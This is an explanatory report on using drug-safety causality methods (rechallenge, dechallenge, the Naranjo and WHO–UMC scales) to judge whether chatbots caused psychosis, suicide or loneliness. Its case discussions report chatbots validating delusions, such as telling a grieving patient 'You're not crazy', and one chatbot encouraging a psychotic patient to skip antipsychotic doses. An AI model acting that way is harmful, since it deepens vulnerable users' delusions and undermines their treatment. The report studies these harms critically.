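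The panel came afterwards because a positive result does not by itself establish the cause. In *Conclusiveness of rechallenge in the interpretation of adverse drug reactions*, Girard (1987) sharply distinguishes the outcome of a rechallenge from the conclusion that the drug was the cause, and warns that people often accept a rechallenge too readily as proof.

### Why repeated reversals are stronger than one

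*Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* ranks a positive rechallenge, in which the harm returns when use resumes, among the strongest kinds of evidence in drug safety. It gives less weight to a positive dechallenge, in which the harm fades when use stops, because a harm that comes and goes may have faded by itself. People improve after a bad spell for many reasons, but they less often get worse again in the weeks just after resuming something.

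Suppose 80% of people like David would improve by three points within three weeks of stopping if the chatbot had been making them worse, and 40% would if it had not. The likelihood ratio for improvement is then 2. If 60% would worsen within three weeks of resuming when the chatbot is a cause, and 15% would when it is not, the ratio for worsening is 4.

| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
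|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Improves after stopping | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Worsens after resuming | 4 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Improves after stopping again | 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Worsens after resuming again | 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each reversal is independent evidence, and the reversals aren't independent if the illness determines when the person uses the chatbot. Someone who opens it at the start of every bad spell and loses interest as the spell ends could show ten perfect reversals even if the chatbot had no effect. David's reversals are more convincing because a provider's mistake determined when he stopped.

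Drug reports rarely describe a harm that, even once, abates when use stops and returns when use resumes. *Suspected cutaneous adverse drug reactions reported with traditional medicines* covers about 3,500 reports of skin reactions in Asia. The reaction abated after the patient stopped the medicine in 52.1% of the reports and returned after reintroduction in 0.3%, or 10 reports.

### What the test assumes

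The reasoning about David holds only if the chatbot's effect fades within a known time, nothing else changes when use stops or resumes, and the first exposure leaves no lasting change.

For many drugs, pharmacologists know how fast the exposure fades. If a drug has a half-life *h*, the fraction left after time *t* is

(1/2)<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>.

*Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a patient whose depression lifted after they stopped taking a diabetes drug and returned after they restarted it. The drug's half-life is about a week and the break lasted two weeks, so about a quarter of the earlier exposure remained when the rechallenge began. The patient's depression score had also apparently started to rise before the dose went back up. The doctors therefore called the rechallenge supportive rather than confirmatory.

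Nobody knows how quickly a chatbot's effect on a belief fades. Mehta and colleagues estimated that one delusional message loses half its influence on a user in less than one turn, but they were predicting the next message and did not estimate how long a conviction lasts. A user can also reread old conversations during a break, and a chatbot with memory switched on can resume the old theme the day the user returns.

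Even when people stop taking a pill, other changes at the same time can make it hard to tell whether stopping it caused an improvement. *Correlation versus Causation?* examines 226 reports of liver and bile-duct reactions to the painkiller flupirtine. In 59 of them, the reporter gave no information about other medicines, and in at least 32 of those 59, the patient improved after stopping flupirtine. But people in pain often take several painkillers, and these patients may have stopped all of them together.

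A first exposure can also change how someone responds to the next one. A person who has recovered from a delusion may recognise the early signs and close the app, which would make a harmful chatbot look safe when use resumes. Or the first episode may have left the person more vulnerable to another, so that a fairly harmless conversation seems to have a large effect.

### A recurrence after returning to ChatGPT

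The best-documented recurrence is that of Ms. A, the UCSF patient who believed that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025, *You're Not Crazy*). She was 26 and worked in medicine. She had worked with language models, but never with chatbots.

| Stage | ChatGPT use | Sleep | Medication | Mental state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | None | Not described | Venlafaxine (an antidepressant) and methylphenidate (a stimulant) | Depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder; no history of psychosis or mania |
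| First episode | Starts using GPT-4o and talks to it through a night | A "36-hour sleep deficit" on call, then another sleepless night | No change described | Becomes convinced she can talk to her brother; enters hospital agitated hours later |
| First hospital stay, about a week | Apparently none | Clonazepam at bedtime when needed | Methylphenidate paused and venlafaxine tapered; three antipsychotics in turn, the last being cariprazine | Delusions resolve fully |
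| After discharge | Resumes long conversations, now with GPT-5 | Not described | Cariprazine stopped; venlafaxine and methylphenidate restarted | No delusions described |
| Recurrence, three months later | Continues | Limited by air travel | As after discharge | Again believes she is in contact with her brother, and that ChatGPT is taking over her phone |
| Second hospital stay, three days | Plans to use it only for work | Not described | Cariprazine again | No persistent delusions |

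The ChatGPT column alone shows a positive dechallenge followed by a positive rechallenge. However, the stimulant, the antidepressant and the antipsychotic also changed when her ChatGPT use did, and both episodes followed a loss of sleep. Each could help explain the pattern. Pierre and colleagues think she had either a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis fuelled by lack of sleep.

Stopping the antipsychotic is a serious rival explanation. *To continue or not to continue?* cites a review of trials in first-episode psychosis in which 53% of patients relapsed within one to two years if they reduced or stopped their medication, compared with 19% of those who stayed on it. In *Dopamine D2/3R availability after discontinuation of antipsychotic treatment*, 14 of 22 patients relapsed within a year of stopping, and six of them restarted treatment within about two months because symptoms had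 returned. Ms. A's first episode was very short, so her risk may have been different.

Recurrence is also common after short psychoses. Psychiatrists traditionally expect 30% of people with a brief psychotic disorder to recover completely, 30% to develop bipolar disorder, 30% to develop schizophrenia, and 10% to have further episodes of the same kind, according to *Fate of the first Brief Psychotic Disorder in hospitalised patients* (Bouguerra, Homri and colleagues, 2023). *Diagnostic stability and long-term outcomes of acute and transient psychotic disorders* (He and Wang, 2026) pooled 14 studies covering 12,920 people with a similar diagnosis and found that only 41% kept it.

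The order of events fits lost sleep as the cause better than it fits the return to ChatGPT. Ms. A first opened ChatGPT after 36 hours without enough sleep, so the chatbot cannot have caused that sleep loss, though it may have helped keep her up the following night. After her discharge, she had extensive conversations with it but no reported delusions until travel cut her sleep again.

ChatGPT's replies had also changed by the second episode. Before the first admission, it warned her that it could not replace her brother, but it also listed traces of his online presence and told her "You're not crazy." She found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", and her second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports the view that the chatbot's role was more coincidental than causal, but they still conclude from the logs of the first episode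 that the chatbot helped those delusions form.

The recurrence therefore adds little to the case against ChatGPT. If 50% of people in her position would relapse within three months when the chatbot had contributed to the first episode, and 40% when it had not, the likelihood ratio would be 1.25, which would raise a 20% probability that it contributed to 24%. An assessor using a causality scale that gives points for a recurrence has to decide first whether this one was a fair test. It would have been a much better test if she had gone back to the same model while sleeping normally and taking the same medicines as in the weeks before.

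### When treatment starts on the same day

*Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* points out that corrective treatment makes it impossible to assess a dechallenge accurately, and psychosis is usually treated. The 13-year-old girl in London had her phone confiscated and received olanzapine and a short course of benzodiazepines. Her mania resolved within three weeks, but no one can tell how much of the recovery was due to the confiscation, the drugs or the passage of time.

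Doctors treating the man who had taken psilocybin and ketamine wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. He was also taking olanzapine, catching up on sleep and staying off psychedelic drugs. He kept improving for weeks after he stopped the olanzapine, which suggests he no longer needed it by then. But he was still avoiding psychedelics and limiting his chatbot use, so Shah and Morrin could not separate their effects.

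A chatbot can also affect a patient's symptoms by interfering with treatment. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with a first psychosis who had improved little after six weeks on antipsychotic tablets. He was spending hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors switched him to a long-acting injection and agreed with him on a plan to delete his chat history, switch off the chatbot's memory and limit his use to short supervised tasks. His delusions weakened over about three months.

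His stability closely tracked how reliably he had his injections. This suggests that the drug kept him stable, but it is also compatible with the chatbot having harmed him. If Noah harmed him mainly by persuading him not to take his tablets, an injection would have blocked the harm even if he had kept talking to Noah. He had been psychotic before his chatbot use escalated, so Noah could at most have worsened or prolonged the illness.

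Most reports of harm lack even this much detail. On the Human Line Project's form, none of the 13 items for relatives covers what happened when the person stopped using the chatbot. Morrin and colleagues coded recovery in 8 of the 185 accounts and ongoing symptoms in 30, and their raters agreed only weakly about who had recovered (a kappa of 0.35). Adding the FDA's two questions to the form would be easy.

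### A randomised dechallenge

Randomly assigning who stops can remove many of these problems. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, a Stanford-led team (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days (306 people) or one day (319 people). Some people become less lonely over two weeks whatever they do, but random assignment should spread them evenly between the groups, which provides the comparison that individual cases lack. The study also tested the effect of stopping, which the four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues could not do because everyone in it used a chatbot.

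Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and accept $40 a week to abstain. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants.

| Outcome, 14-day group compared with 1-day group | During the two weeks | Two weeks after use resumed |
|---|---|---|
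| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Emotional state | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Social support | +0.10 | – |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | – |
| Self-reported time using AI | – | −0.43 |

The figures are in standard deviations. A fall of 0.10 is small and would move someone from the middle of a normal distribution of loneliness to about the 46th percentile. Participants described asking relatives for recipes and colleagues for ideas instead of asking the AI, which could plausibly have reduced their loneliness. They also knew which group they were in, so their expectations of the break could explain some of the difference.

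Unequal dropout is a further weakness. In the 14-day group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the 1-day group. If the people who left the 1-day group were those whose social lives were improving, two weeks without AI would look better than it was. Assuming that the 0.10 was the difference in the final survey and that dropouts from the 14-day group resembled those who stayed, the effect would vanish if the missing quarter of the 1-day group had become about 0.4 standard deviations less lonely than the rest (0.10/0.257). Zhao and colleagues got similar results after weighting the data to correct for dropout, which makes this less likely, but weighting can only correct for differences that researchers have measured.

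### Why the loneliness did not return

The follow-up does not rule out AI as the cause of people's loneliness, because it did not meet the conditions for a rechallenge. People went back to AI and their loneliness did not return. Under the simple rule, this would count as a negative rechallenge and mean that AI was not the cause.

The 14-day group had not fully gone back to using AI. They reported spending less time on it than the 1-day group did, although usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. The break may also have had a lasting effect. Someone who started having lunch with a colleague during the fortnight, for example, could have kept doing so once they could use ChatGPT again. Two weeks may also be too short for any loneliness to build up again. Stopping helped people more if they had had their accounts for longer, but the benefit was unrelated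 to how much time they spent on AI each day. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines through long use.

The lasting difference does not prove that AI had been making people lonely, either. At the follow-up, the 14-day group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the 1-day group, though they had not when the 14 days ended. Some of them may simply have been pleased to have finished a hard challenge.

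A better test of rechallenge would also randomise when people return. Half of those who had stopped could go back after two weeks and half after six, and the researchers could compare the groups in week six. This would show whether loneliness rises when use resumes, without relying on each person's decision about how much to resume.

### Why ordinary users cannot settle rare harms

The experiment found no significant effect on emotional state, but this is almost no evidence about psychosis or suicide. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07% of users for possible psychosis or mania, and its estimate that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. They caution that nobody outside the company has validated these figures. At those rates, 625 users would include 0.4 and 0.9 such people,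 respectively.

A trial would need about 67,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.07% to 0.035% at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing the groups' averages would not help. If AI made one user in 1,000 worse by three standard deviations and had no effect on anyone else, the average would move by 0.003 standard deviations, about a thirtieth of the effect on loneliness.

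The wrong people also volunteer. Ben, who thought he had to rescue his chatbot, would hardly have abandoned it for $40 a week.

### Recovery that would have come anyway

A brief psychotic disorder by definition lasts less than a month. If Anna has one, she will recover within a month of falling ill whether or not her sister takes away her phone. Families also tend to step in when symptoms are at their worst, and most changes from that point are improvements.

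Recovery can itself lead a person to stop using a chatbot. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas report that as the 19-year-old's conviction weakened, he began to express disappointment with Noah for misleading him. A patient who feels this way is likely to use a chatbot less, and a relative looking back a year later may remember the drop in use as coming first. Dates in the chat log can show whether use fell before the symptoms did.

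An assessor should therefore ask who decided to end the use and why. A stop caused by a broken phone, an unpaid bill or a provider's error is better evidence than one the patient chose, because the illness had less influence on when the use ended.

### Beliefs that outlast their cause

Some harms continue after their cause has gone. Psychiatrists have long seen this in *folie à deux*, in which one person takes on another's delusion. *Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters* describes the historical types, including *folie imposée*, in which the recipient's delusions disappear after the two people separate, and *folie communiquée*, in which they persist.

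The case of the twins in that report is close to a repeated dechallenge. One twin had been diagnosed with schizophrenia ten years before, but earlier records showed that her symptoms resolved shortly after each separation from her sister, who remained psychotic. The repetition makes it more believable that the separations helped, though she may also have received hospital care during them.

If chatbots can pass on or strengthen delusions in a similar way, some of those delusions will persist after the person stops using the chatbot. A negative dechallenge is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot played no part in starting the belief. It is better evidence that the chatbot is not keeping the belief going now, provided the person has also stopped rereading the old conversations.

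### Distress at losing the chatbot

People can get worse when use stops because they miss the chatbot. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes treating intense attachment to a chatbot as a possible behavioural addiction, and researchers have measured distress among users after companion services changed. The most extreme individual case is the Florida man whose grief at losing his ChatGPT persona ended in his death. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) reports that he was 35, had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, and had become convinced that OpenAI had "killed" a sentient being called Juliette.

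On a drug safety form, his worsening would count as a negative dechallenge, which is normally evidence that the product did not cause the harm. But in his case, losing the product was part of the harm. Assessors should record grief, agitation and attempts to get the chatbot back separately from the original symptoms. If Clara cries for a week after losing access but stops hearing from her father, a single overall score would hide both the worsening and the improvement.

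### Deaths

No one can observe a dechallenge after a death. The FDA form allows for this by offering "doesn't apply" alongside yes and no, and analysts should not treat that answer as a "no". Four of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed describe a suicide. Recording those four as "did not improve after stopping" would count the worst outcomes as evidence that the chatbot was not the cause.

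Earlier breaks in use may still be informative. If Adam Raine stopped using ChatGPT for a week during a family holiday, for example, his messages to friends before, during and after that week might show whether his state of mind changed. One such week would be weak evidence, because a holiday also changes many other things, but several breaks for different reasons would be stronger evidence.

### The ethics of deliberate re-exposure

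Doctors sometimes restart a drug that may have harmed a patient. Patients with tuberculosis need effective drugs, so doctors may restart treatment after a liver injury while monitoring the patient's blood. *Correlation versus Causation?* recommends such a rechallenge only if the patient needs the drug for a serious disease and no alternative exists.

Sending Anna back to six hours a day with the chatbot would fail both conditions, because she has no medical need for it and could use other tools for any practical task. Blood tests can warn of a failing liver, but there is no good equivalent for a returning delusion. Her consent would also be unreliable, because even if she agreed to the test while well and told her doctors to end it at the first sign of trouble, a person who is becoming psychotic often loses the ability to recognise that sign. The answer would mainly benefit other people,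 while she would risk another psychosis.

### Accidental re-exposure and safer trials

However, people do resume use on their own. Among the 226 flupirtine reports, 15 described a rechallenge, mostly by patients who took the drug again without medical supervision. The outcome was known in 14, and the reaction returned or worsened in 13 of those. That is a high proportion, but patients whose livers were fine the second time were less likely to be reported.

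Clinicians could gather similar evidence about chatbots by asking patients about breaks in use. Au Yeung and colleagues recommend a "technological history" for psychiatric patients that includes how they responded to periods without the system. To help judge cause, the clinician should also record the dates of the break, who decided on it, the model and memory setting before and after it, and any change in sleep, medication or drug use.

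Many recovered patients will return to AI for work, as Ms. A planned to. Her doctors could use that return as a modest test by having her start with short daytime sessions with the memory off, keep a sleep diary, and avoid changing her medication in the same month. The purpose would be to protect her, with any evidence a by-product. Doctors should not delay an antipsychotic to make the effect of stopping AI use easier to judge.

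Trials of stopping use carry less risk than trials of resuming it. Researchers could recruit heavy users who have no psychosis and already want to cut down, randomise the week each person starts cutting down, and ask them daily about sleep, mood and how certain they feel of unusual ideas. Some people feel distressed when they lose a chatbot, so even this trial would need a clinician on call and a way to restore access.

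Other tests involve no patient. The man who had taken psilocybin later put the same prompt into a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. Investigators can make such comparisons systematically by giving several models a patient's old messages, or by simulating conversations based on real cases, as *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* does. The results can show that one model's replies were more dangerous than another's, but not that the patient would have stayed well with the safer model.

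## Scoring a case with a causality scale

Drug assessors mostly use two causality scales, the Naranjo scale, which adds up points, and the World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO–UMC) system, which matches each case against written criteria. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a validated causality scale for harm from AI systems, so grading a chatbot case means adapting a drug scale.

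### The Naranjo scale

*A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) sets out ten questions with fixed points for each answer, and "Do not know" always scores 0.

| | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | Did the event appear after the patient received the drug? | +2 | −1 |
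| 3 | Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antagonist? | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | Did it reappear when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| 5 | Are there alternative causes that could have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 |
| 6 | Did it reappear when the patient received a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| 7 | Was the drug present in blood or other fluids at a toxic concentration? | +1 | 0 |
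| 8 | Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| 9 | Did the patient react similarly to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| 10 | Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means a definite reaction to the drug, 5 to 8 a probable one, 1 to 4 a possible one, and 0 or less a doubtful one. The highest possible total is 13.

Timing, dechallenge and rechallenge (questions 2, 3 and 4) contribute at most 5 of those 13 points. A case with the right order of events, a clear recovery and a clear recurrence, but nothing else in its favour, would only just reach "probable".

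No question covers how abruptly the harm began. Anna's ten-day latency earns 2 points, as would a latency of ten months. The course before exposure affects the score only through the questions about the order of events and alternative causes. Ben's belief about the captive mind would earn 2 points for order, but his general decline would lose 1 because it began before he used the chatbot.

### The WHO–UMC categories

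The WHO–UMC system has no points. Its criteria, as reproduced by NTEP, India's tuberculosis programme, are:

| Category | Time from drug to event | Other explanations | Stopping and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Disease or other drugs cannot explain it | Plausible response to stopping; satisfactory rechallenge if necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs are unlikely to explain it | Reasonable response to stopping; no rechallenge required |
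| Possible | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs could also explain it | Information on stopping may be missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable but not impossible | Disease or other drugs are plausible explanations | – |
| Conditional | – | – | Assessors need more data or are still examining them |
| Unassessable | – | – | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

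"Certain" also requires that the event be a specific, objective disorder or a recognised effect of the drug.

Latency matters more here than on the Naranjo scale, because the assessor has to judge whether the interval is plausible. For many drugs, earlier studies show how soon a reaction usually starts. Nobody knows this for chatbots and psychosis, so an assessor could call almost any interval plausible. Like the Naranjo scale, this one has no criterion for how abruptly the harm began.

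The two methods also treat rival explanations differently. On the Naranjo scale, an alternative cause lowers the score, but a recurrence can raise it again. Under WHO–UMC, a disease or another drug that could well explain the event keeps the case at "possible", however strong the other evidence is. This difference would explain the disagreements that *Comparison of agreement and rational uses of the WHO and Naranjo … tools* (Mittal, 2015) found in 200 Indian drug reports. The methods gave the same grade in 176 (88%), and the other 24 were all "possible" under WHO–UMC and "probable" under Naranjo.

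The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* describes the system as a practical tool for single reports and says that identifying a safety signal typically takes more than one report. The centre doesn't require its own method; its reporting software accepts four methods, including Naranjo's, according to its *Documenting causality assessments*.

### Translating the questions to chatbot use

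| | Version for a chatbot | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have earlier reports shown conclusively that this kind of use can cause this harm? | Carries over; for psychosis the answer is still no |
| 2 | Did the first sign of harm come after the exposure named in the claim? | Carries over |
| 3 | Did the harm lessen after use stopped? | Carries over, without the antagonist |
| 4 | Did it return after the same kind of use resumed? | Needs a definition of re-exposure |
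| 5 | Could illness, lost sleep, drugs or another event have caused it alone? | Carries over |
| 6 | – | No counterpart to a placebo |
| 7 | – | No counterpart to a blood level |
| 8 | Did the harm rise and fall with the amount or intensity of use? | Needs a definition of dose |
| 9 | Did the person have a similar reaction to this or another chatbot before? | Carries over once "similar" has a definition |
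| 10 | Do records from the time confirm the harm? | Needs a rule for psychiatric symptoms |

The antagonist in question 3 is a drug that blocks the suspected drug's own action, as naloxone does with opioids. Antipsychotics treat psychosis whatever its cause, so improvement on an antipsychotic does not earn the point.

Re-exposure needs a definition because the chatbot may have changed by the time someone returns to it. An assessor could count a return as re-exposure only if the model, memory setting and kind of conversation are the same, and otherwise answer "do not know".

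Dose is harder to score because it could mean hours per day, messages sent, or the number of replies that endorsed the belief, and published cases seldom measure any of these. Abesadze and colleagues note that one commentary in their review did not systematically measure how intensively people had used chatbots. Because a worsening illness can itself increase use, the point for question 8 is most secure when something outside the person, such as a message limit, changed the amount of use.

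On the placebo question, "no" earns a point because it implies that the patient took a placebo and stayed well. An assessor who answers "no" because nobody gave a placebo adds a point for a test that never took place, which could move a case from 4 to 5 and so from "possible" to "probable". For a chatbot, the right answer is "do not know". One published use of the scale, *Heparin-Induced Hyperkalemia Assessment Utilizing the Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale*, mistakenly warns that answering "no" would lower the score.

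Even for drugs, papers disagree about what counts as objective evidence. *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia* (Hariri, 2026) gave a point for objective confirmation of a psychosis. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) used a rule that classed all psychiatric disorders as subjective symptoms, which earn no points. A chat log can confirm that a person wrote something strange, but this is evidence of the harm, not of its cause.

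Without questions 6 and 7, the maximum score for a chatbot case is 11. For psychosis it is 10, because no conclusive reports exist. A rating of "definite" still requires 9, so a psychosis case could lose only one point. If the person never went back to the chatbot, it could score at most 8. Lowering the thresholds to compensate would be arbitrary, since nobody has justified the original ones.

Naranjo and colleagues also covered harm caused by losing a drug. For a withdrawal reaction, the assessor answers question 3 by checking whether the reaction eased when the drug was restored, and question 4 by checking whether it came back when the drug was stopped again. An assessor could score grief over a lost chatbot the same way, by checking whether the grief eased when access returned.

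### Scoring Ms. A twice

Ms. A is the UCSF patient who came to believe she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. The table shows scores for her first episode, with the recurrence three months later counted as the rechallenge. A generous assessor accepts the order of events at face value, and a strict one gives no credit for a change that something else could explain.

| | Generous | Strict | Reason |
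|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports | 0 | 0 | Hers was among the first detailed clinical cases |
| 2. Order | +2 | +2 | Doctors saw delusions only after she had used ChatGPT |
| 3. Stopping | +1 | 0 | She began antipsychotics and paused her stimulant at the same time |
| 4. Resuming | +2 | 0 | She had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep |
| 5. Alternatives | −1 | −1 | Lost sleep and stimulants can cause psychosis |
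| 6. Placebo | 0 | 0 | No counterpart |
| 7. Blood level | 0 | 0 | No counterpart |
| 8. Dose | 0 | 0 | Nobody separated the effect of more use from the effect of less sleep |
| 9. Earlier reaction | 0 | 0 | She had never used a chatbot |
| 10. Objective evidence | +1 | 0 | Doctors observed the psychosis, but no physical test can confirm it |
| **Total** | **5, probable** | **1, possible** | |

The generous total of 5 is just high enough for "probable", so withholding credit for either the recovery or the recurrence lowers the case to "possible". The total is 4 without the point for recovery, 3 without the points for recurrence, and 2 without both. The generous and stricter scores are both defensible under the scale's wording, because questions 3 and 4 do not require the assessor to rule out other changes. Under WHO–UMC the case is "possible" either way, since her mood disorder and medication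 could also explain the psychosis.

The strict score still gives 2 points for the order of events, which may be too many. In her first conversations with ChatGPT, Ms. A tried to find out whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". Pierre and colleagues do not say whether she already had this idea when she opened the program. If she did, it could have been the first sign of the delusion, and question 2 would score −1. The strict total would then be −2, or "doubtful", and the generous total would be 2. The time-stamped log might settle this if her first message about her brother already expressed a conviction.

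Naranjo and colleagues advise scoring every drug a patient was taking and treating the highest-scoring one as the most likely cause. Ms. A's stimulant, methylphenidate, scores slightly higher than ChatGPT on generous scoring. Psychosis is a recognised reaction to stimulants (+1 on question 1), hers began while she was taking one (+2), it improved after doctors paused the drug (+1), and it returned after she restarted it (+2). Subtracting 1 for alternative causes and adding 1 for objective evidence gives 6. The whole difference comes from question 1, which favours an old drug over a new product.

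Scoring each cause separately also ignores that causes may act together. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* notes that the Naranjo scale covers one drug at a time and ignores interactions. If Ms. A became psychotic only because she combined a stimulant, a sleepless night and ChatGPT, all three were causes, but each loses a point because of the other two.

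Drug assessors face the same choices, as a case reported by Hariri shows. A 27-year-old soldier developed delusions about three and a half months into a tuberculosis treatment that included cycloserine, a drug known to cause psychosis. Increasing doses of olanzapine over several weeks helped only partly. Two days after doctors stopped the cycloserine, his score on a psychiatric rating scale had fallen from 52 to 25. Hariri gave the point for improvement despite the olanzapine, and subtracted one because other drugs in the treatment could have been responsible. The total was 4, or "possible", but Hariri notes that answering "no" to the question about alternatives would have made it 7, or "probable". The article's summary gives the score as 5 and calls it "possible", although 5 is "probable" on the scale.

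### Scoring a death

After a death, nobody can answer questions 3 and 4. The maximum score for a chatbot case falls to 8, so a death can never be rated "definite", even if the chatbot caused it. WHO–UMC is stricter when read literally, because "probable" requires a reasonable response to stopping, so any death would be "possible" at best.

Adam Raine's case, for example, scores 2, or "possible". His death came after he began using ChatGPT (+2), his earlier suicidal thoughts are an alternative cause (−1), and the death is an objective fact (+1). An assessor who accepted his parents' allegation that talk of self-harm increased with his use might add a point for dose, bringing the total to 3.

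A score of 2 with this pattern gives little information about the particular case. *Herpetic anterior uveitis following COVID-19 vaccines* reports nine patients with eye inflammation, whose cases all scored 2 in the same way. Each case got 2 points for order and 1 for objective evidence, lost 1 for alternative causes, and got nothing for stopping or restarting.

The choice of outcome affects the score more than the dose question does. If the alleged harm is Adam's suicidal thinking instead of his death, the answer to question 2 is "no", because he said in a message that it began at about age 11. Alternative causes take off another point, so the total is −2, or "doubtful". His parents could still be right that ChatGPT made his thoughts worse, but to score that claim, an assessor would have to treat the *worsening* as the event and date its onset separately.

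### How far raters agree

Naranjo and colleagues tested their scale on 63 published cases. Two doctors and four pharmacists first sorted the cases using the usual definitions of definite, probable, possible and doubtful. Pairs of raters agreed on 41% to 57% of the cases, with kappas of 0.21 to 0.37. Six weeks later the same raters used the scale, and agreement rose to between 83% and 92%.

Later groups have not matched this. Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011) compared the Naranjo scale with their own flowchart in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment Tool*. In *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017) had a pharmacist and three pharmacy students apply ten methods to cases from a Brazilian hospital.

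| Study | Cases | Raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naranjo and colleagues | 63 published reports | 6 | Naranjo 0.69–0.86 between pairs |
| Gallagher and colleagues | 40 hospital admissions of children | 7 | Naranjo 0.45, Liverpool 0.48 |
| Gallagher and colleagues | 40 further admissions | 7 | Naranjo 0.44, Liverpool 0.60 |
| Varallo and colleagues | 44 hospital reactions | 4 | Naranjo 0.20, WHO–UMC 0.36 |

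Raters may agree more easily on published cases, which tend to be clearer and better documented than everyday ones. Chatbot cases are likely to resemble everyday cases, or to be even less clear and less well documented.

The same raters can also reach very different grades with different methods. Gallagher and colleagues' seven raters assessed the first 40 admissions with each method, making 280 assessments per method. They graded 8 as "definite" with Naranjo and 125 as "definite" with the Liverpool flowchart. Some of these children had repeatedly developed fever and low white-cell counts during chemotherapy. The raters unanimously considered these definite drug reactions, yet the Naranjo totals stayed below the 9 points needed for "definite". On the Naranjo scale, "do not know" scores 0, so missing information lowers the grade just as evidence against the drug does.

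Question 5 is the weakest point of the scale. It caused the most disagreement in the original study, and Gallagher and colleagues think its wording makes it hard to answer "no". Changing the answer from "no" to "yes" lowers the score by 3 points, almost the width of a band. In chatbot cases, the answer depends largely on whether an unnoticed illness came first, which is often what is in dispute.

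Even if raters agreed perfectly, their grades could still be wrong. Naranjo and colleagues admitted that no definite standard existed, so they used the consensus of three experts, but all three experts had co-written the paper. Mittal wrote in 2015 that neither Naranjo nor WHO–UMC had been validated. Nobody has confirmed that the Naranjo scale is valid in children, which matters for chatbot cases involving teenagers.

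A case report on a cancer immunotherapy, *Tislelizumab-induced hyperosmolar diabetic ketoacidosis complicated with rhabdomyolysis in hepatocellular carcinoma patients*, adds that long latencies, delayed reactions and missing rechallenge data can make Naranjo scores less accurate. It suggests a separate scale for reactions to such drugs. Chatbot harms have the same three problems, but designing a scale for them would require cases whose cause is already known.

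### Language models as raters

The US regulator's database received more than two million drug reports in 2025, and several groups have tried using language models to grade them. In 2026, three studies compared the models' grades with those of human experts.

*Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on the Naranjo questions for 723 reports. On question 2, the human assessors scored 0 in 99% of cases because the reports lacked treatment dates. The model often gave 2 points anyway because it inferred from the context that the event came after the drug. Agreement on this question was 63.6%, with a kappa of 0.011, hardly better than chance.

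This error would be especially damaging in chatbot cases. A relative who writes that someone "got into ChatGPT and ended up in hospital" implies an order of events but gives no dates. A model that treats that order as established awards the points for timing based on how the relative told the story.

On a sample of 100 reports, GPT-5.2 gave the same final grade as the experts in 45%. Tuning the temperature, which controls how random the output is, separately for each case raised this to 72%. But the tuning used the experts' answers, so the improvement may not carry over to reports that no expert has scored. Heckmann and colleagues also cite a 2007 study in which five senior experts judged 31 pairs of drugs and events and agreed with a kappa of only 0.05, so a model that disagrees with one panel might agree with another.

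Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, tested two versions each of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 on 337 drug assessments from 55 cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with a kappa of 0.641. Three human experts had reached a kappa of 0.762 with one another after two practice rounds in which they discussed how to interpret the criteria.

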